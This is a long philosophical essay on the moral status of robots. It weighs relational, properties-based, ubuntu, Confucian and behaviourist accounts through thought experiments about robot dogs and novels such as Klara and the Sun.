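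Müller holds that damaging a robot may wrong an owner who is attached to it, which can explain why people are reluctant to harm a cherished robot dog. He says that such things have a "derived moral status", as do his teddy bear and the flag of his football club, and compares this status to the value of money. His view accounts for most of what people would want to say about the dog. It would not satisfy the family, who think they owe the dog something, but on Müller's view they are wrong about this because they have a false belief about the dog's mind.

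### People who relate to the same robot differently

A group of soldiers became so attached to Boomer, a military robot, that they gave it two medals and a funeral. Barrow agrees with relational theorists that the soldiers honoured Boomer because of their relationship with it, since they would not have done the same for another robot of the same model. But an outsider might see only one machine among many. According to Barrow, a relational account makes both attitudes correct, so it cannot guide anyone when the two conflict. He quotes Kęstutis Mosakas's complaint that without central moral properties or principles to rely on, people get stuck in "a sea of relative judgements".

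The complaint about guidance also applies to relational accounts. A family that wants to know how to treat its robot dog gets little help from being told that everything depends on whether the dog feels pain, if nobody can find out. But under the properties account, the family at least knows what to look for. The family with the ignored dog would have a reason to call the engineer, whereas a relational account gives them no obvious reason to investigate.

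Mosakas (2024), in *Rights for Intelligent Robots?*, lists social isolation, partiality and relativism among the problems for Coeckelbergh's and Gunkel's relational accounts. He had earlier illustrated the isolation problem with Robinson Crusoe. Crusoe has no social relations on his island, so on a relational account he would seem to lack moral status, while Paro, a robot seal, would have it because nursing-home residents are fond of it. Mosakas thinks nobody in their right mind would put Paro before Crusoe.

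A relational theorist could answer that Crusoe had parents, and that anyone who has to choose between him and Paro forms a relation with him by considering the choice. But if considering something is enough for a relation, then the toaster also has one when someone considers whether to rescue it. The ignored dog is a harder example than Crusoe because it does have relations. Its family handles it every week, but they relate to it as a thing, much as Odysseus related to the slave girls he hanged. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel want to criticise relations of that kind, so they need a standard for judging relations beyond whether they exist.

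*On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026), a chapter that defends the properties account, raises five objections to the relational approach. The first is that the approach makes moral status depend on human recognition. The chapter also objects that the approach leaves out AI that is not social. A program that schedules deliveries overnight doesn't interact with people, so if it could suffer, it would be even less likely than the ignored dog to be welcomed into a household. Another objection is the potential for exploitation, which might arise because the owner of a profitable machine would have a motive for not relating to it in a way that gave it moral status.

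Barrow applies the point about recognition to Gunkel in particular. Gunkel criticises earlier ethics because human beings set the criteria for moral status and then acted as "judge and jury" on who met them. Barrow argues that Gunkel drops the fixed criteria but still leaves human beings to decide who has moral status, one case at a time. Even if human beings have to do the judging in any human ethics, on a properties account they are wrong when they judge that the ignored dog has no moral status. They could not be wrong about this if their response settled the dog's status.

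### Responses that companies design for

*Dangerous liaisons* (2025) gives a reason to expect mismatches like those of the cherished dog and the ignored dog in practice. It argues that people often relate morally to others in mistaken ways, and that social AI increases the risk because its makers design it to evoke moral responses. Social AI displays traits and imitates forms of interaction that would matter morally in dealings with a human or an animal. If people cannot trust the moral appearance of these interactions, they need further grounds for identifying the relations in which they properly ascribe moral status.

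The article also discusses human beings. Some philosophers hold that human moral status, too, comes from practices in which people learn to respect each other, not from typically human traits. These philosophers also need a way to identify practices that have gone wrong.

The fact that something was designed to prompt a response does not show that the response is mistaken. Breeders have shaped dogs for centuries to be friendly and appealing, and a spaniel is still pleased to see its owner. Design misleads people only if it produces signs of feelings that aren't there. The argument therefore assumes that it is a moral mistake to relate to something as if it had feelings when it has none, and a determined relational theorist will deny this. She can say that the family that cherishes its robot dog is wrong about whether it has feelings but relates to it perfectly well.

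However, she then has to accept that the company could give its next model a higher moral status by improving the whimper, if customers responded more warmly. It could also lower a dog's status by giving it an irritating voice. Whether the company wrongs its customers by doing this is a separate question. This is a problem for the relational account because a marketing department could change what people owe to a robot for the robot's own sake without making the robot better or worse off.

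### Whether a whole town can be mistaken

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel deny that their account makes every view of moral status equally acceptable. A good test of their replies is whether someone who accepts them can say that the family that ignores its dog is mistaken.

One reply appeals to Coeckelbergh's idea that moral status is a social fact, which no individual can change just by disagreeing. *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* adds that only some claims about moral status make sense within a particular linguistic community. This allows for mistakes. If a town has long treated robot dogs as members of the household, a newcomer who kicks one and says it has no moral status is wrong. Müller's description of the relational turn as reducing moral status to "a random act of will" is therefore too harsh.

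But the reply helps the dogs only if the town already thinks they matter. Suppose that everyone in another town keeps robot dogs in cupboards, and the social fact there is that these dogs do not matter. A girl takes one out because she correctly believes it is in pain, and tells her neighbours that it matters. On this account her claim is false, although she alone has noticed the dog's pain. If she persuaded the town, her claim would become true, but nobody could say that she had been right from the start. Most people want to say that the early opponents of slavery were right from the start. Müller counts the loss of moral progress among the drawbacks of relativism, and this version of the relational account seems to share it.

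The girl's father may tell her that the robot is only a machine. *Is moral status done with words?* argues that Coeckelbergh's view undermines meaningful moral disagreement by treating such claims as declarations, and proposes that they are assertions. If they are declarations, the girl and her father are like two people trying to give the same boat different names. Treating the claims as assertions comes closer to how the two would see it themselves, as a disagreement in which one of them is wrong.

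Coeckelbergh also appeals to pragmatism, which treats moral status as a problem that people have to resolve in a social situation. This might give him the standard he needs, because some solutions to a problem are better than others. But the cupboard is quite a good solution for a family that wants a tidy living room. It is a bad one only if the dog's interests also count, and whether they count is what the family has to resolve.

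Coeckelbergh and Gunkel prefer to describe their position as ethical pluralism, which Charles Ess places between absolutism and relativism. On his view, cultures can share norms while interpreting and applying them differently. Some cultures bury their dead and others burn them, and both may be showing respect, but a culture that threw its dead on a rubbish heap would not be. A pluralist of this kind can call a response mistaken, but does so by appealing to a norm that holds whatever relation people have.

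Barrow develops Mosakas's criticism into a dilemma. Gunkel needs a norm for ranking responses to say that one is better than another, but supplying one would return him to the kind of fixed moral centre that he rejects in other theories. A norm that mentions no properties, such as the demand to take responsibility for how one responds, may not help him escape, because the family with the ignored dog might sincerely meet it. They have talked it over with the children, listened to the whimpering and concluded that it is a recording. To find fault with them, Gunkel would need a norm requiring them to find out whether the dog was suffering, or at least to allow for the possibility.

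Another reply draws on perspectivism. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh cite Rosi Braidotti, who respects viewpoints from different embodied positions and regards perspectivism as an antidote to relativism. This provides a good criticism of the family, who have considered how the cupboard looks from the living room but not what it is like inside. But the criticism works only if there is a viewpoint inside the cupboard. The ignored dog, unlike the disregarded dog, has a viewpoint because it has a mind.

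The most promising reply comes from Gunkel's use of Levinas. If the other makes a claim on people before they know anything about it, then their obligation does not come from their response, and a family, or even the whole town, can be failing the dog by not responding. This also answers Müller, who reconstructs the view as saying that people create moral status by feeling responsible. On Gunkel's account, people would be responsible whether or not they felt it.

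However, all four dogs whimper the same way. If the ignored dog's whimper obliges its family to respond, so does the disregarded dog's, although nothing is or could be wrong with that dog. Gunkel has to say either that both families are failing their dogs or that neither is. He may be willing to say that both are, because neither family can be certain what is inside its dog. That would be a reasonable case for caution, but the families would then owe the same caution to a doll with a recorded cry, unless they could learn something about the doll that released them from it. The reply also gives him no way to say that the family with the cherished dog has responded too much.

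It is also hard to reconcile with another part of the account. *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* makes moral status depend partly on "how we decide to respond". If the decision settles the dog's status, a family that decides to put the dog in a cupboard has not overlooked anything. If instead the claim comes first and the family can decide wrongly, the dog's status does not depend on the decision. Gunkel could reply that the claim obliges people to respond in some way and that status depends on which way they choose. But deciding what to do with the dog is already a response, so the family that ignores it has met its obligation.

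### Combining the two accounts

In *Putting the Pragmatic Account of Moral Status to Work*, Showler (2024) defends keeping both properties and relations, as the basis of two strategies for deciding how to regard robots and not as rival theories of what moral status is. People who use the individualist strategy pick out the properties that matter and check who has them. This is useful when people with different moral outlooks must agree on a rule, as members of a research ethics board do when they give special weight to sentience. People who use the relational strategy examine how their language, history and habits have shaped their view of who counts morally. This will not settle many disputes but, like a good film, it can change what people notice.

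Each strategy has a constraint. A property can give people a reason to act, but only if their values and roles make it matter to them. Relational theorists have to accept that citing a property is sometimes appropriate. Otherwise, Showler thinks, they cannot explain why so many people find it reasonable to cite a cat's ability to feel pain as a reason not to pull her tail.

This proposal does better with the ignored dog than a purely relational account does, provided that the family object to cruelty to animals, as most people do. Pain already matters to them, so they are mistaken by their own standards when they wrongly believe that their dog feels none. The proposal does less well with a family who know that the dog is in pain but have no values that make its pain matter to them. The constraint on properties implies that the pain gives this family no reason to stop, whereas on an ordinary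 properties account it gives anyone a reason to stop.

Showler's article replies to two objections from John-Stewart Gordon. One is that it is not clear enough when people should use each strategy. Suppose a care home wants to recycle a cherished robot dog after its owner has moved to another ward. The staff and the residents' families need a rule they can all accept, which favours the individualist strategy, and a rule based on sentience would let the home recycle the dog. But the home may also need to reflect on how it treats things its residents love, which favours the relational strategy. Showler expects such reflection to change, over time, which properties people regard as relevant. That is a plausible description of how policies develop, but it does not tell the staff whether to recycle the dog now.

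Gordon also objects that the proposal appears to conflate what grounds moral status with how people should make ethical decisions. When a hospital follows an excellent rule for deciding which patients to isolate, the rule does not make anyone infectious. Likewise, a good strategy for deciding how to regard the four dogs does not settle which of them have moral status. Showler makes the two accounts compatible largely by asking about justification instead of status. He has practical reasons for this, but anyone who wants to know whether the girl in the town of cupboards was right still has to ask about status.

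Nancy Jecker's view suggests a more direct combination. According to *Universalism, Pluralism, and the Moral Status of Social Robots* (2024), which replies to her, she regards personhood as a cluster concept, meaning that several different sets of conditions are each sufficient for it and none is necessary. Personhood is usually a higher standing than bare moral status, but one can adapt the idea so that either sentience or a place in a household is enough for the same moral status. Mosakas argues that relations cannot be the *sole* basis for moral consideration, and then also considers a hybrid approach.

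On the two-route view, every dog except the disregarded one has moral status. The ignored dog is no longer an objection to basing moral status on relations, because it has that status without them. The cherished dog remains a difficulty, and the truth requirement now applies only to the relational route. A theorist who accepts the requirement will deny that the cherished dog gains moral status by this route, while one who rejects it will have to explain why the family's love gives strangers a reason to spare the dog for its own sake.

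Suppose the houses of the cherished dog and the ignored dog catch fire, and a firefighter has time to save only one dog. The cherished dog's family would be heartbroken to lose it, which is a strong reason to save it, but that reason concerns the family. Only the ignored dog would suffer in the fire, so only it needs her help for its own sake. The two-route view gives both dogs moral status, so its defenders must explain why the ignored dog has the stronger claim, and the natural explanation is that it can feel pain.

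## Relational accounts that require something of the robot

Müller's pencils do nothing in return for his care, so a relational theorist can deny them moral status without mentioning sentience, by counting only relations in which the other party can play some part. Several philosophers have proposed conditions of this kind. Each condition depends on some fact about the robot that people can get wrong. People also have to be right about the robot's mind if the condition concerns its inner states, rather than only its conduct and its place in their lives.

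### The capacity to commune

Thaddeus Metz, who works on African ethics, bases moral status on the capacity to take part in communal relationships with human beings. In *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022) call his view "modal relationism". It is modal because it concerns the relationships a being could have, whether or not it has them.

Metz distinguishes between the subjects and objects of a communal relationship. A being can be a *subject* if it can think of itself as part of a "we", try to share goals with others, sympathise with them and act for their sake. It can be an *object* if others can relate to it in this way, even if it could never respond. A father who sings to his newborn daughter is a subject of their relationship, while she is so far only an object of it. On Metz's view, human persons have the highest moral status because they have the capacity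 to be both.

Being a subject clearly requires inner states, since a robot can make a sympathetic face without sympathising. Being an object requires that something can be good or bad for the robot. An owner who includes her AIBO in her "we" may believe that she is showing it solidarity, but if nothing can be good or bad for it, she is mistaken, because she cannot act for its sake. One could relax the condition to include anything towards which people can feel friendly, but then pencils would qualify too.

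On the stricter reading, a robot has moral status only if it has something like a welfare, and the highest status only if it can also sympathise. When a family loves a robot that has no mind, this reading has the same implications as the status reading of the truth requirement. As with Nyholm's condition, though, the family's beliefs don't affect the robot's status. On this view, the thief therefore has a reason to spare any robot that can commune, and Crusoe keeps his moral status on the island.

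Wareham (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood*, applies Metz's account to AI. He first rejects the view that only human beings can be persons, because it would arbitrarily exclude a machine that reproduced all human functioning and experience. Metz's account raises a subtler difficulty because a being's status depends on how it can relate to humans in particular. Wareham argues that AI could nonetheless, in principle, be persons with the same moral status as people. He does not claim that anyone will build such a machine, or that Metz's account is better than its Western rivals.

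Metz's conclusion is more cautious than the saying "a person is a person through other persons" might suggest. Other people can help a being develop, as parents help a child, but on his account they cannot give it a capacity it lacks, so Mori could not have made her robot dog a person by treating it as one for eight years.

### Klara and Adam

Jecker, Atuire and Ajei also start from ubuntu, a southern African philosophy whose name roughly means "humanness", but they require much less of a robot's inner life. They compare two robots from novels. In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, Klara is the companion of Josie, a seriously ill girl. Josie's mother plans for Klara to take Josie's place if Josie dies. Klara eventually concludes that this could never have worked, because what was special about Josie lay in the people who loved her.

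Adam, a robot in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, is sentient and far cleverer than his owner, Charlie. He discovers that Charlie's girlfriend, Miranda, lied in court to convict the man who had raped her friend, and he reports her. He also donates the money he has earned for the couple. Miranda goes to prison, which threatens their plan to adopt a small boy, and Charlie hits Adam on the head with a hammer.

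Jecker and colleagues conclude that Klara is a person and Adam is not. By "person" they mean a being with high moral status, and they hold that a being is a person if and only if it communes with others and shows pro-social virtues such as loyalty, kindness and generosity. Sentience is not a condition. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* defends a properties account that emphasises rationality, intelligence, autonomy and self-awareness, and that account would presumably favour Adam.

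Both conditions are supposed to concern conduct. Jecker and colleagues cite Darian Meacham and Matthew Studley, who argue that a robot can provide real care through expressive movement, whatever its internal states. Klara can therefore be a person even if Josie is wrong about whether Klara feels affection, but not if Josie is wrong about whether Klara is loyal. A robot that joined its owners in serious crimes would not be a person, however well it fitted into the household. Jecker and colleagues thus drop the requirement that beliefs about a robot's feelings be true, but keep a similar requirement for beliefs about its behaviour.

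Loyalty and kindness are probably not only behaviour. Jecker and colleagues consider the objection that, without sentience, Klara can act compassionately but cannot *be* compassionate. They reply that many African relational thinkers do not regard consciousness as necessary for personhood. For example, communities have duties to their ancestors, who are not sentient, for as long as they keep up their ties with them. Some Western environmental philosophers also value species and ecosystems, which feel nothing. These examples support the claim that something can matter without having feelings, but not that it can be compassionate without them, which is what the objection denied.

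A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because an inspector is watching is not honest, even though he acts as an honest man would. If pro-social virtues include motives in this way, Klara has them only if she has the motives, so the account again requires beliefs about her mind to be true. This is easy to miss in Klara's case because she narrates the novel. Readers know her thoughts and don't doubt that she means well, whereas Josie sees only what Klara does.

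The meaning of "pro-social" also needs explaining, and is one of three points on which Jecker and colleagues answer John-Stewart Gordon in *Two Steps Forward*. Adam's gift to charity was generous to strangers but disastrous for the people he lived with. He fails as a person only if obligations to one's household count for more than generosity to strangers. That is a reasonable moral view, but it seems a strange basis for deciding a being's moral status.

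Adam has some moral status even though he is not a person. Jecker and colleagues draw on the thought of the Bulsa, a people of northern Ghana, who hold that any being in a relationship with humans deserves some respect. People may reprogram a dangerous robot or even destroy it, but Charlie was wrong to smash Adam in a rage. The two demanding conditions therefore determine whether a robot has *high* moral status, while a lower status requires only a relationship with humans. A robot dog that felt nothing would have this lower status in a family that cherished it, whatever the family believed about its mind. Müller's objection applies again to this lower status, unless only social beings can have the right kind of relationship.

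### Reciprocity and solidarity

*Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots* (Friedman, 2022) makes an argument that also draws on ubuntu but is much less favourable to robots. It introduces the argument with a 2019 documentary about Chuck, a man from Texas who tries to start a romance with Harmony, a humanoid sex robot. In ubuntu philosophy, people become "fully human" by developing a moral character through relationships of equality, reciprocity and solidarity with others; being biologically human is not enough. Friedman argues that nobody can experience these with a robot, so if Chuck sees much less of other people because he has Harmony, he loses the relationships in which he could have developed a better character.

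Whether a robot can reciprocate depends on the definition of reciprocity. Nyholm and colleagues report one from social robotics, on which reciprocity means returning favours. A robot can meet this definition by its conduct alone, and in one experiment people enjoyed dealing with computer programs that did. But a vending machine also meets it, in a way. Friedman needs a stronger sense, in which each party recognises the other and can let the other down.

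Nyholm and colleagues adapt a case from Yorick Wilks in which a care robot gives an elderly woman bad advice about what to wear for the weather, and she falls ill. When a relative complains, the company points to the small print, under which customers use the robot at their own risk. The relative could be angry with a careless nurse and expect her to feel sorry, but there is no point in being angry with the robot. Reciprocity in this stronger sense requires inner states, or at least an ability to answer for what one has done, and imitating such reciprocity may be deceptive.

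If Chuck believes that Harmony cares about him, their relationship is reciprocal only if his belief is true. This is the relation reading of the truth requirement, and Nyholm's argument about mutual love also supports it. But Friedman is concerned with what happens to Chuck and does not try to settle Harmony's moral status. To conclude that Harmony has none, we would also have to assume that only beings capable of reciprocity have moral status, which is hard to believe. A man in the last stages of dementia cannot reciprocate or be held responsible for anything, yet people can wrong him. A theorist could treat reciprocity as sufficient for moral status but not necessary, or follow Metz and allow some beings to have moral status as objects of a relationship.

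The same man's case is a problem for Friedman's own argument, because his daughter can surely become a better person by caring for him even though he gives nothing back. Perhaps the difference is that he benefits from her care, while Harmony gains nothing from Chuck's care. If so, having a welfare matters at least as much as reciprocating.

### Why writers who draw on ubuntu disagree

Wareham thinks that AI could be persons, Jecker and colleagues think that some sentient robots would not be persons, and Friedman thinks that robots could keep human beings from becoming fully human. Much of this apparent conflict comes from two senses of "person". Wareham illustrates them with a story about President Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia, who reportedly puzzled his guests by saying that Margaret Thatcher was "truly a person". He was praising her character, but to someone used to the ordinary Western sense,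 he seemed to be confirming that she was human.

In the threshold sense, a person is any being with certain basic rights and duties. In the perfectionist sense, which is more common in African thought, personhood is an excellence that people achieve to different degrees or not at all. Wareham asks whether AI could be a person in the threshold sense, while Friedman asks whether humans can achieve the excellence in the company of robots. Both could be right, because a robot might have full rights while its owner became lonelier and more selfish by living with it.

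They also discuss different machines. Friedman writes about existing humanoid robots such as Sophia, which has a human face and a chatbot. Jecker and colleagues acknowledge that today's robots are not like Klara.

One of the two real disagreements that remain is whether excellence affects moral status. According to Jecker and colleagues, the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye and many others hold that an individual's moral status rises with excellence in relationships and falls with failure. Wareham knows of nobody who thinks that a being must be excellent to have the entitlements of a threshold person. On his distinction between excellence and threshold personhood, Adam's disloyalty would be a fault, but he might still have full rights.

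Wareham's position seems more plausible. If Miranda's brother had reported her and given her savings away, the family might never have spoken to him again, but nobody would have thought his life mattered less. Jecker and colleagues partly allow for this, because they hold that people owe certain conduct to every human being, even one who is not a person. But this means that a robot must earn, through good behaviour, some of the treatment that human beings are owed from birth.

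The other disagreement is about whether communing partly consists of inner states. Metz includes sympathy, while Jecker and colleagues consider expressive behaviour enough. Ubuntu's best-known saying, "I am because we are", does not settle this, because it is about how much people owe to a community, not what a machine would need to belong to one.

### Respect for a role

Alexis Elder comes closest to stating the truth requirement outright. In *How could you even ask that?* (Elder, 2020), she writes that relational accounts neglect "the importance of truth-conditions for beliefs" about those to whom people think they are related. She cites Nyholm for this, although the lines that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote from him mention properties, not beliefs. She thinks philosophers who look only at inner states make the opposite mistake of neglecting relationships.

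Elder begins with friendship. Friends not only produce pleasant feelings in each other but also open themselves to each other's point of view, which is difficult if one of them doesn't have a point of view. Aristotle thought that pretending to love a friend for his character is worse than counterfeiting money, because friendship is worth more. Confucius valued *xin*, the quality of someone whose deeds match his words. Elder therefore accepts that inner states matter in friendship and that beliefs about them should be true.

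Elder does not make moral consideration depend on friendship. In Confucian ethics, people owe something to those who occupy certain roles, even those unworthy of the role. The legendary king Shun had parents who repeatedly tried to kill him. He protected himself from them but kept honouring their role. He married without asking their permission, because they would have refused out of spite and he would have come to resent them. Shun did not falsely believe that his parents were good, and Elder thinks that people can likewise respect a robot's role as a carer or companion without falsely believing that it is a person.

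Her other model is the funeral. The Confucian philosopher Xunzi defended elaborate rites for the dead, though he did not think the dead benefited from them. Mourners know that the corpse is no longer the person they loved, but they cannot treat it as rubbish, and the rites let them act on their attachment without being overcome by disgust. Elder thinks that soldiers' funerals for robots can be justified similarly. On this account the condition is observable, since anyone can see what role a robot has played. People meet the truth requirement by honouring the robot without mistaking what it is.

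It is less clear that this gives the robot moral status. Elder prefers the broader term "moral considerability", which she also applies to works of art and religious objects. She defends rituals mainly because people learn through them to be considerate. But she adds that people should not think of a robot as a tool for practising consideration, because that would spoil the practice. An owner should treat the robot as valuable in itself, although the reason for doing so lies in human character and relationships.

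This is psychologically sensible. A shy man may join a choir on his doctor's advice and benefit only once he has forgotten the advice and begun to care about the singing. But the effects of an attitude do not make it correct. Elder gives owners a good reason to *regard* a robot as mattering for its own sake, but leaves open whether the robot does. The comparison with Shun's parents is imperfect because they had moral status apart from their role.

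### Irreplaceability and shared activity

In *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, Liu and Wang (2026) argue that a social robot's moral status should depend on how irreplaceable it is in people's social relations, rather than on capacities or virtues. They assess this "relational continuity" by how deeply interaction with the robot is embedded in social life, how much people depend on its functions, and how strong the emotional connection is.

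Someone could apply all three without settling whether the robot has a mind, as long as the emotional connection can be one-sided. Mori's robot dog would do well on the first and third but badly on the second, since nobody depended on it for any task. If Mori was attached to it because she thought it was fond of her, her mistake would raise its moral status. The proposal therefore doesn't require beliefs about the robot's mind to be true, but it does require people to be right about the robot's place in their lives. They can be wrong about that too, since people sometimes don't realize how much they depend on something until it breaks.

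However, irreplaceability seems to measure something other than moral status. A blind man may have used the same white stick every day for thirty years, and it may have been his late wife's last present to him. No other stick could replace it, but it has no moral status. Liu and Wang could answer that a stick does not interact with anyone, but they would then need to explain why interaction matters so much more than dependence and love. Conversely, a night watchman without friends or family may be very easy to replace, and this does not make him matter less. The standard is meant for social robots, but Liu and Wang need a reason for judging robots by a standard that would be unacceptable for people.

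In *Not Relational Enough?*, Puzio (2024) thinks that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel have not taken relations far enough, because they still picture a person and a robot as separate individuals who then interact, and still refer to properties, though only as these appear to people. On her "eco-relational" approach, beings enact properties such as intelligence, with particular bodies in particular surroundings, rather than simply having them. A bird finds its way back to a feeding place by a bodily sense of the landscape, and a dolphin is not unintelligent because it cannot use a computer. Some activities also belong to humans and machines together. When a surgeon operates with a robot, each adjusts to the other, and together they do something neither could do alone.

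Like Dennett's later view of belief, this makes it easier to defend saying, for example, that a robot vacuum cleaner "knows its way around the flat", but it helps much less with remarks about pain.

Puzio states no condition that a robot must meet to have moral status, so her approach implies nothing either way about the truth requirement. She does concede that how people ought to treat an entity cannot depend only on their subjective relationship with it. Something besides the owner's attachment must therefore count, but she does not say what.

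### Whether a capacity to relate is just another property

If a robot must be able to commune to have moral status, the argument for its status follows the three steps of the properties account, with the capacity to commune in place of sentience. Sætra raised a similar objection about Paro's capacity to win affection. The objection is stronger against Metz, because winning affection depends on what people happen to like, whereas the robot itself would have to sympathise.

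A defender of Metz can reply that a capacity to relate is itself relational. Salt in a sealed jar is soluble, but we can't explain solubility without mentioning a liquid. Likewise, we can't explain the capacity to commune without mentioning others to commune with. On this view, the capacity also matters because communal relationships matter, whereas a defender of sentience thinks pain and pleasure matter even in a creature that could never relate to anyone.

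That is a real difference in what the two theories value, but it does not affect the truth requirement. Two identical robots would be equally able to commune even if one lived at the centre of a family and the other had never left its box, so people would have to learn about the robots, not the family, to find out whether they had moral status. Metz's account may deserve to be called relational, but a false belief about a robot's mind has the same consequences under it as under a properties account. Its condition for the highest status also satisfies what Köhler calls Orthodoxy, since only something with mental states can sympathise.

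Jecker and colleagues can resist the objection better. On their account, a robot becomes a person gradually, as a community incorporates it. Klara in the shop window and Klara after years with Josie might have exactly the same capacities and still differ in moral status. Her status depends partly on her virtues, which are properties, but also on what has happened between her and other people, which inspecting her alone would not reveal.

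However, Jecker and colleagues do not let relations decide everything. They imagine Klara-Q+, a robot that relates to Josie better than any human being could. Other things being equal, they would still save a human over Klara-Q+, although their own standard implies that Klara-Q+ should come first. They explain that people judge from a human standpoint, and they answer the charge of favouring one species by citing Jeff McMahan's idea that human beings are connected by a "tie of birth". That tie is a relation, so the account stays relational, but no robot could acquire it by communing.

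## Whether behaviour can justify the belief or replace it

A caretaker locking up a school hears whimpering from a shed and thinks there is a dog inside. Her belief is true if there is one. It is justified if she has good evidence, and whimpering is normally good evidence of a dog, even if this time it comes from a toy. But suppose she knows the pupils keep robot dogs in the shed, and that a neighbour's spaniel went missing that afternoon. She might put the chance of a real dog at one in five. She would then not be justified in believing there is a dog inside, but she should still open the door, because it takes a minute and a real dog would otherwise spend the night without water.

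Whether the truth requirement is met depends only on whether the robot in the shed has feelings. Someone who thinks that nobody can check a robot's mind might require only that the owner's belief in its feelings be justified, or that it have a realistic chance of being true. A bolder proposal is to ignore the belief and let out anything that whimpers.

### Ethical behaviourism

Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, argues in three steps:

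1. If a robot behaves roughly like a being that most people agree has significant moral status, people should give the robot the same status.
2. Robots can behave roughly like such beings.
3. So it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

The likeness need only be rough, because no two human beings behave exactly alike, and it would be odd to deny a robot moral status over a difference as trivial as never scratching its nose. But the behaviour has to be consistent. If a colleague limps into your office, you have reason to think he was faking if you see him sprinting the next day, but not if he limps everywhere and complains to everyone. Danaher wants people to check a robot's apparent pain the same way. He thinks only more behaviour can expose a fake, because nobody can observe the pain itself.

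Danaher defends the first step by appealing to this limit on what people can know. People infer from others' behaviour that they are conscious, so if consciousness is to guide how people treat each other, behaviour must be enough to establish it. He considers a philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature that acts just like a human being but experiences nothing. He says people should treat it like anyone else, because they could not tell the difference and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. When a reviewer asked about a confirmed zombie, Danaher replied that no evidence could be strong enough to outweigh the creature's behaviour.

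Danaher also argues from consistency that if we think we owe a mouse something because it squeals, we must either accept similar duties to a robot that squeals in the same circumstances or stop relying on squeals. Anything we relied on instead would also be a pattern of behaviour, which a robot might display. The standard a robot would have to meet could be quite low, since chickens and mice have a limited range of behaviour. Danaher also thinks it is worse to exclude a being that matters than to include one that does not. He leaves open whether any present robot meets the standard.

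Danaher considers his view compatible with Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's account, since both focus on how a robot presents itself. But on his view, a robot that behaved like a person would have the same moral claim whether it lived with a loving family or had no name and no human company. The four robot dogs that behaved alike would all get the same treatment, including the two in cupboards. His view is also prescriptive, which he says the relational account isn't meant to be.

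It is less clear whether behaviour is supposed to justify the belief in a robot's mind or make it unnecessary. In one article, Danaher writes that what goes on inside "does not matter from an ethical perspective", which suggests that the belief is unnecessary. But he also allows there that sentience may be what ultimately gives a being moral status, with behaviour as sufficient evidence of it. In *What Matters for Moral Status*, he separates what gives a being moral status from what counts as evidence of it and how to draw conclusions from that evidence, and says explicitly that his theory is about evidence. On this theory, if something acts like a moral patient, people are probably warranted in believing that it is one. Musiał (2023), in *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception*, regards this as a significant revision, because Danaher now admits that he cannot be strictly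 neutral about what grounds moral status.

The later version of ethical behaviourism competes with the truth requirement only on the justification reading. It can justify an owner in treating her robot as a moral patient, but it cannot give the robot a moral status it would otherwise lack. If moral status depends on sentience and the robot feels nothing, then everyone who followed the evidence was wrong about the robot's status, even though their belief was reasonable.

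### Design and make-up as evidence

Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, agrees that people infer minds from behaviour but thinks they do so by looking for the best explanation, not by comparing one creature with another. He imagines a robot animal that looks for food like a hamster, roars like a lion when someone hits it, and wags its tail at kind words. No real animal behaves like this, so there is nothing to compare it with. Yet if a robot dog with the same processing could feel pain, presumably this robot could too. People credit hamsters, lions and dogs with feelings despite their different behaviour, because feelings best explain what each does.

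This changes what counts as evidence, because an explanation may have rivals. When a living dog screams and shrinks from a kick, pain is the best explanation. For a robot dog that does the same, there are two candidates:

- It screams because it feels pain.
- It screams because its designers made it scream when someone kicks it.

Smids thinks the second is far more plausible, because nobody knows how to build a robot that feels pain, and doing so would complicate the design without improving how the robot behaves. The robot also has nothing like the nerves and brain that dogs and people inherited from common ancestors. Smids says people should use everything they know about a robot when they ask whether it feels, but he does not say that only biological creatures can feel.

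Danaher's example of an alien husband seems to count against Smids. A woman learns that her loving husband of twenty years is an alien with a silicon-based biology. It would be cruel to decide that he no longer matters, so his moral status seems not to depend on what he is made of. But Smids can accept this, because the best explanation of the alien's kindness is still that he cares about her. If she learned instead that a company had built him to copy a good husband and had scripted his kind remarks, she would have reason to wonder whether he cared, even though his behaviour had been the same.

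Danaher replies that evidence about inner workings itself depends on behaviour. Scientists worked out what parts of the brain do by observing how people behaved when those parts were damaged. Some people with congenital hydrocephalus lack brain structures that most people have but behave fairly normally, and he finds it hard to accept that they could lack moral status because of the missing structures. He concludes that behaviour is the more reliable evidence.

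Danaher is probably right about where the knowledge came from, but it doesn't follow that behaviour should always prevail. Doctors presumably learned to read X-rays by looking at legs that were obviously broken, yet they can now use an X-ray to show that a man who limps and groans has no fracture. Danaher could also say that a robot's inner workings are part of its behaviour, since he defines behaviour broadly enough to include brain activity. That would bring him close to Smids, but a robot dog with nothing like a nervous system would then no longer count as behaving like a dog, and far fewer robots would meet his standard.

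### Whether such views can avoid claims about minds

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) describes creatures that give to charity, keep their word and sometimes betray people, but feel no empathy or guilt. Nyholm and colleagues cite her on moral patients, but her argument is mainly about moral agents, beings that are responsible for what they do. She argues that a being is responsible for hurting someone only if it understands what hurting is, and that it can understand this only if it has felt pain itself. On her view, a robot that carries a woman's shopping is following an instruction, not acting for a reason, because it does not know what aching arms feel like.

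A baby isn't responsible for anything but can still be wronged, so robots could be moral patients even if they aren't responsible for anything either. To rule this out, we need the further premise that only beings with feelings can be wronged. Danaher could accept this premise and still claim that a robot's behaviour is good evidence of its feelings. Véliz replies that she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but she can't prove it of rocks either, so the burden of proof is on those who say that algorithms are sentient. But unlike a rock, a robot that screams has given some sign of pain, and anyone who dismisses that sign needs a reason, such as Smids's point about design.

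Köhler asks whether any view can grant moral status to robots without taking a position on what minds are. He calls such views "minimalism". A minimalist must give a sufficient condition for granting moral status that people can check without knowing whether something has a mind, and that is plausible without further assumptions about minds. He tests ethical behaviourism with two cases adapted from the philosopher Ned Block.

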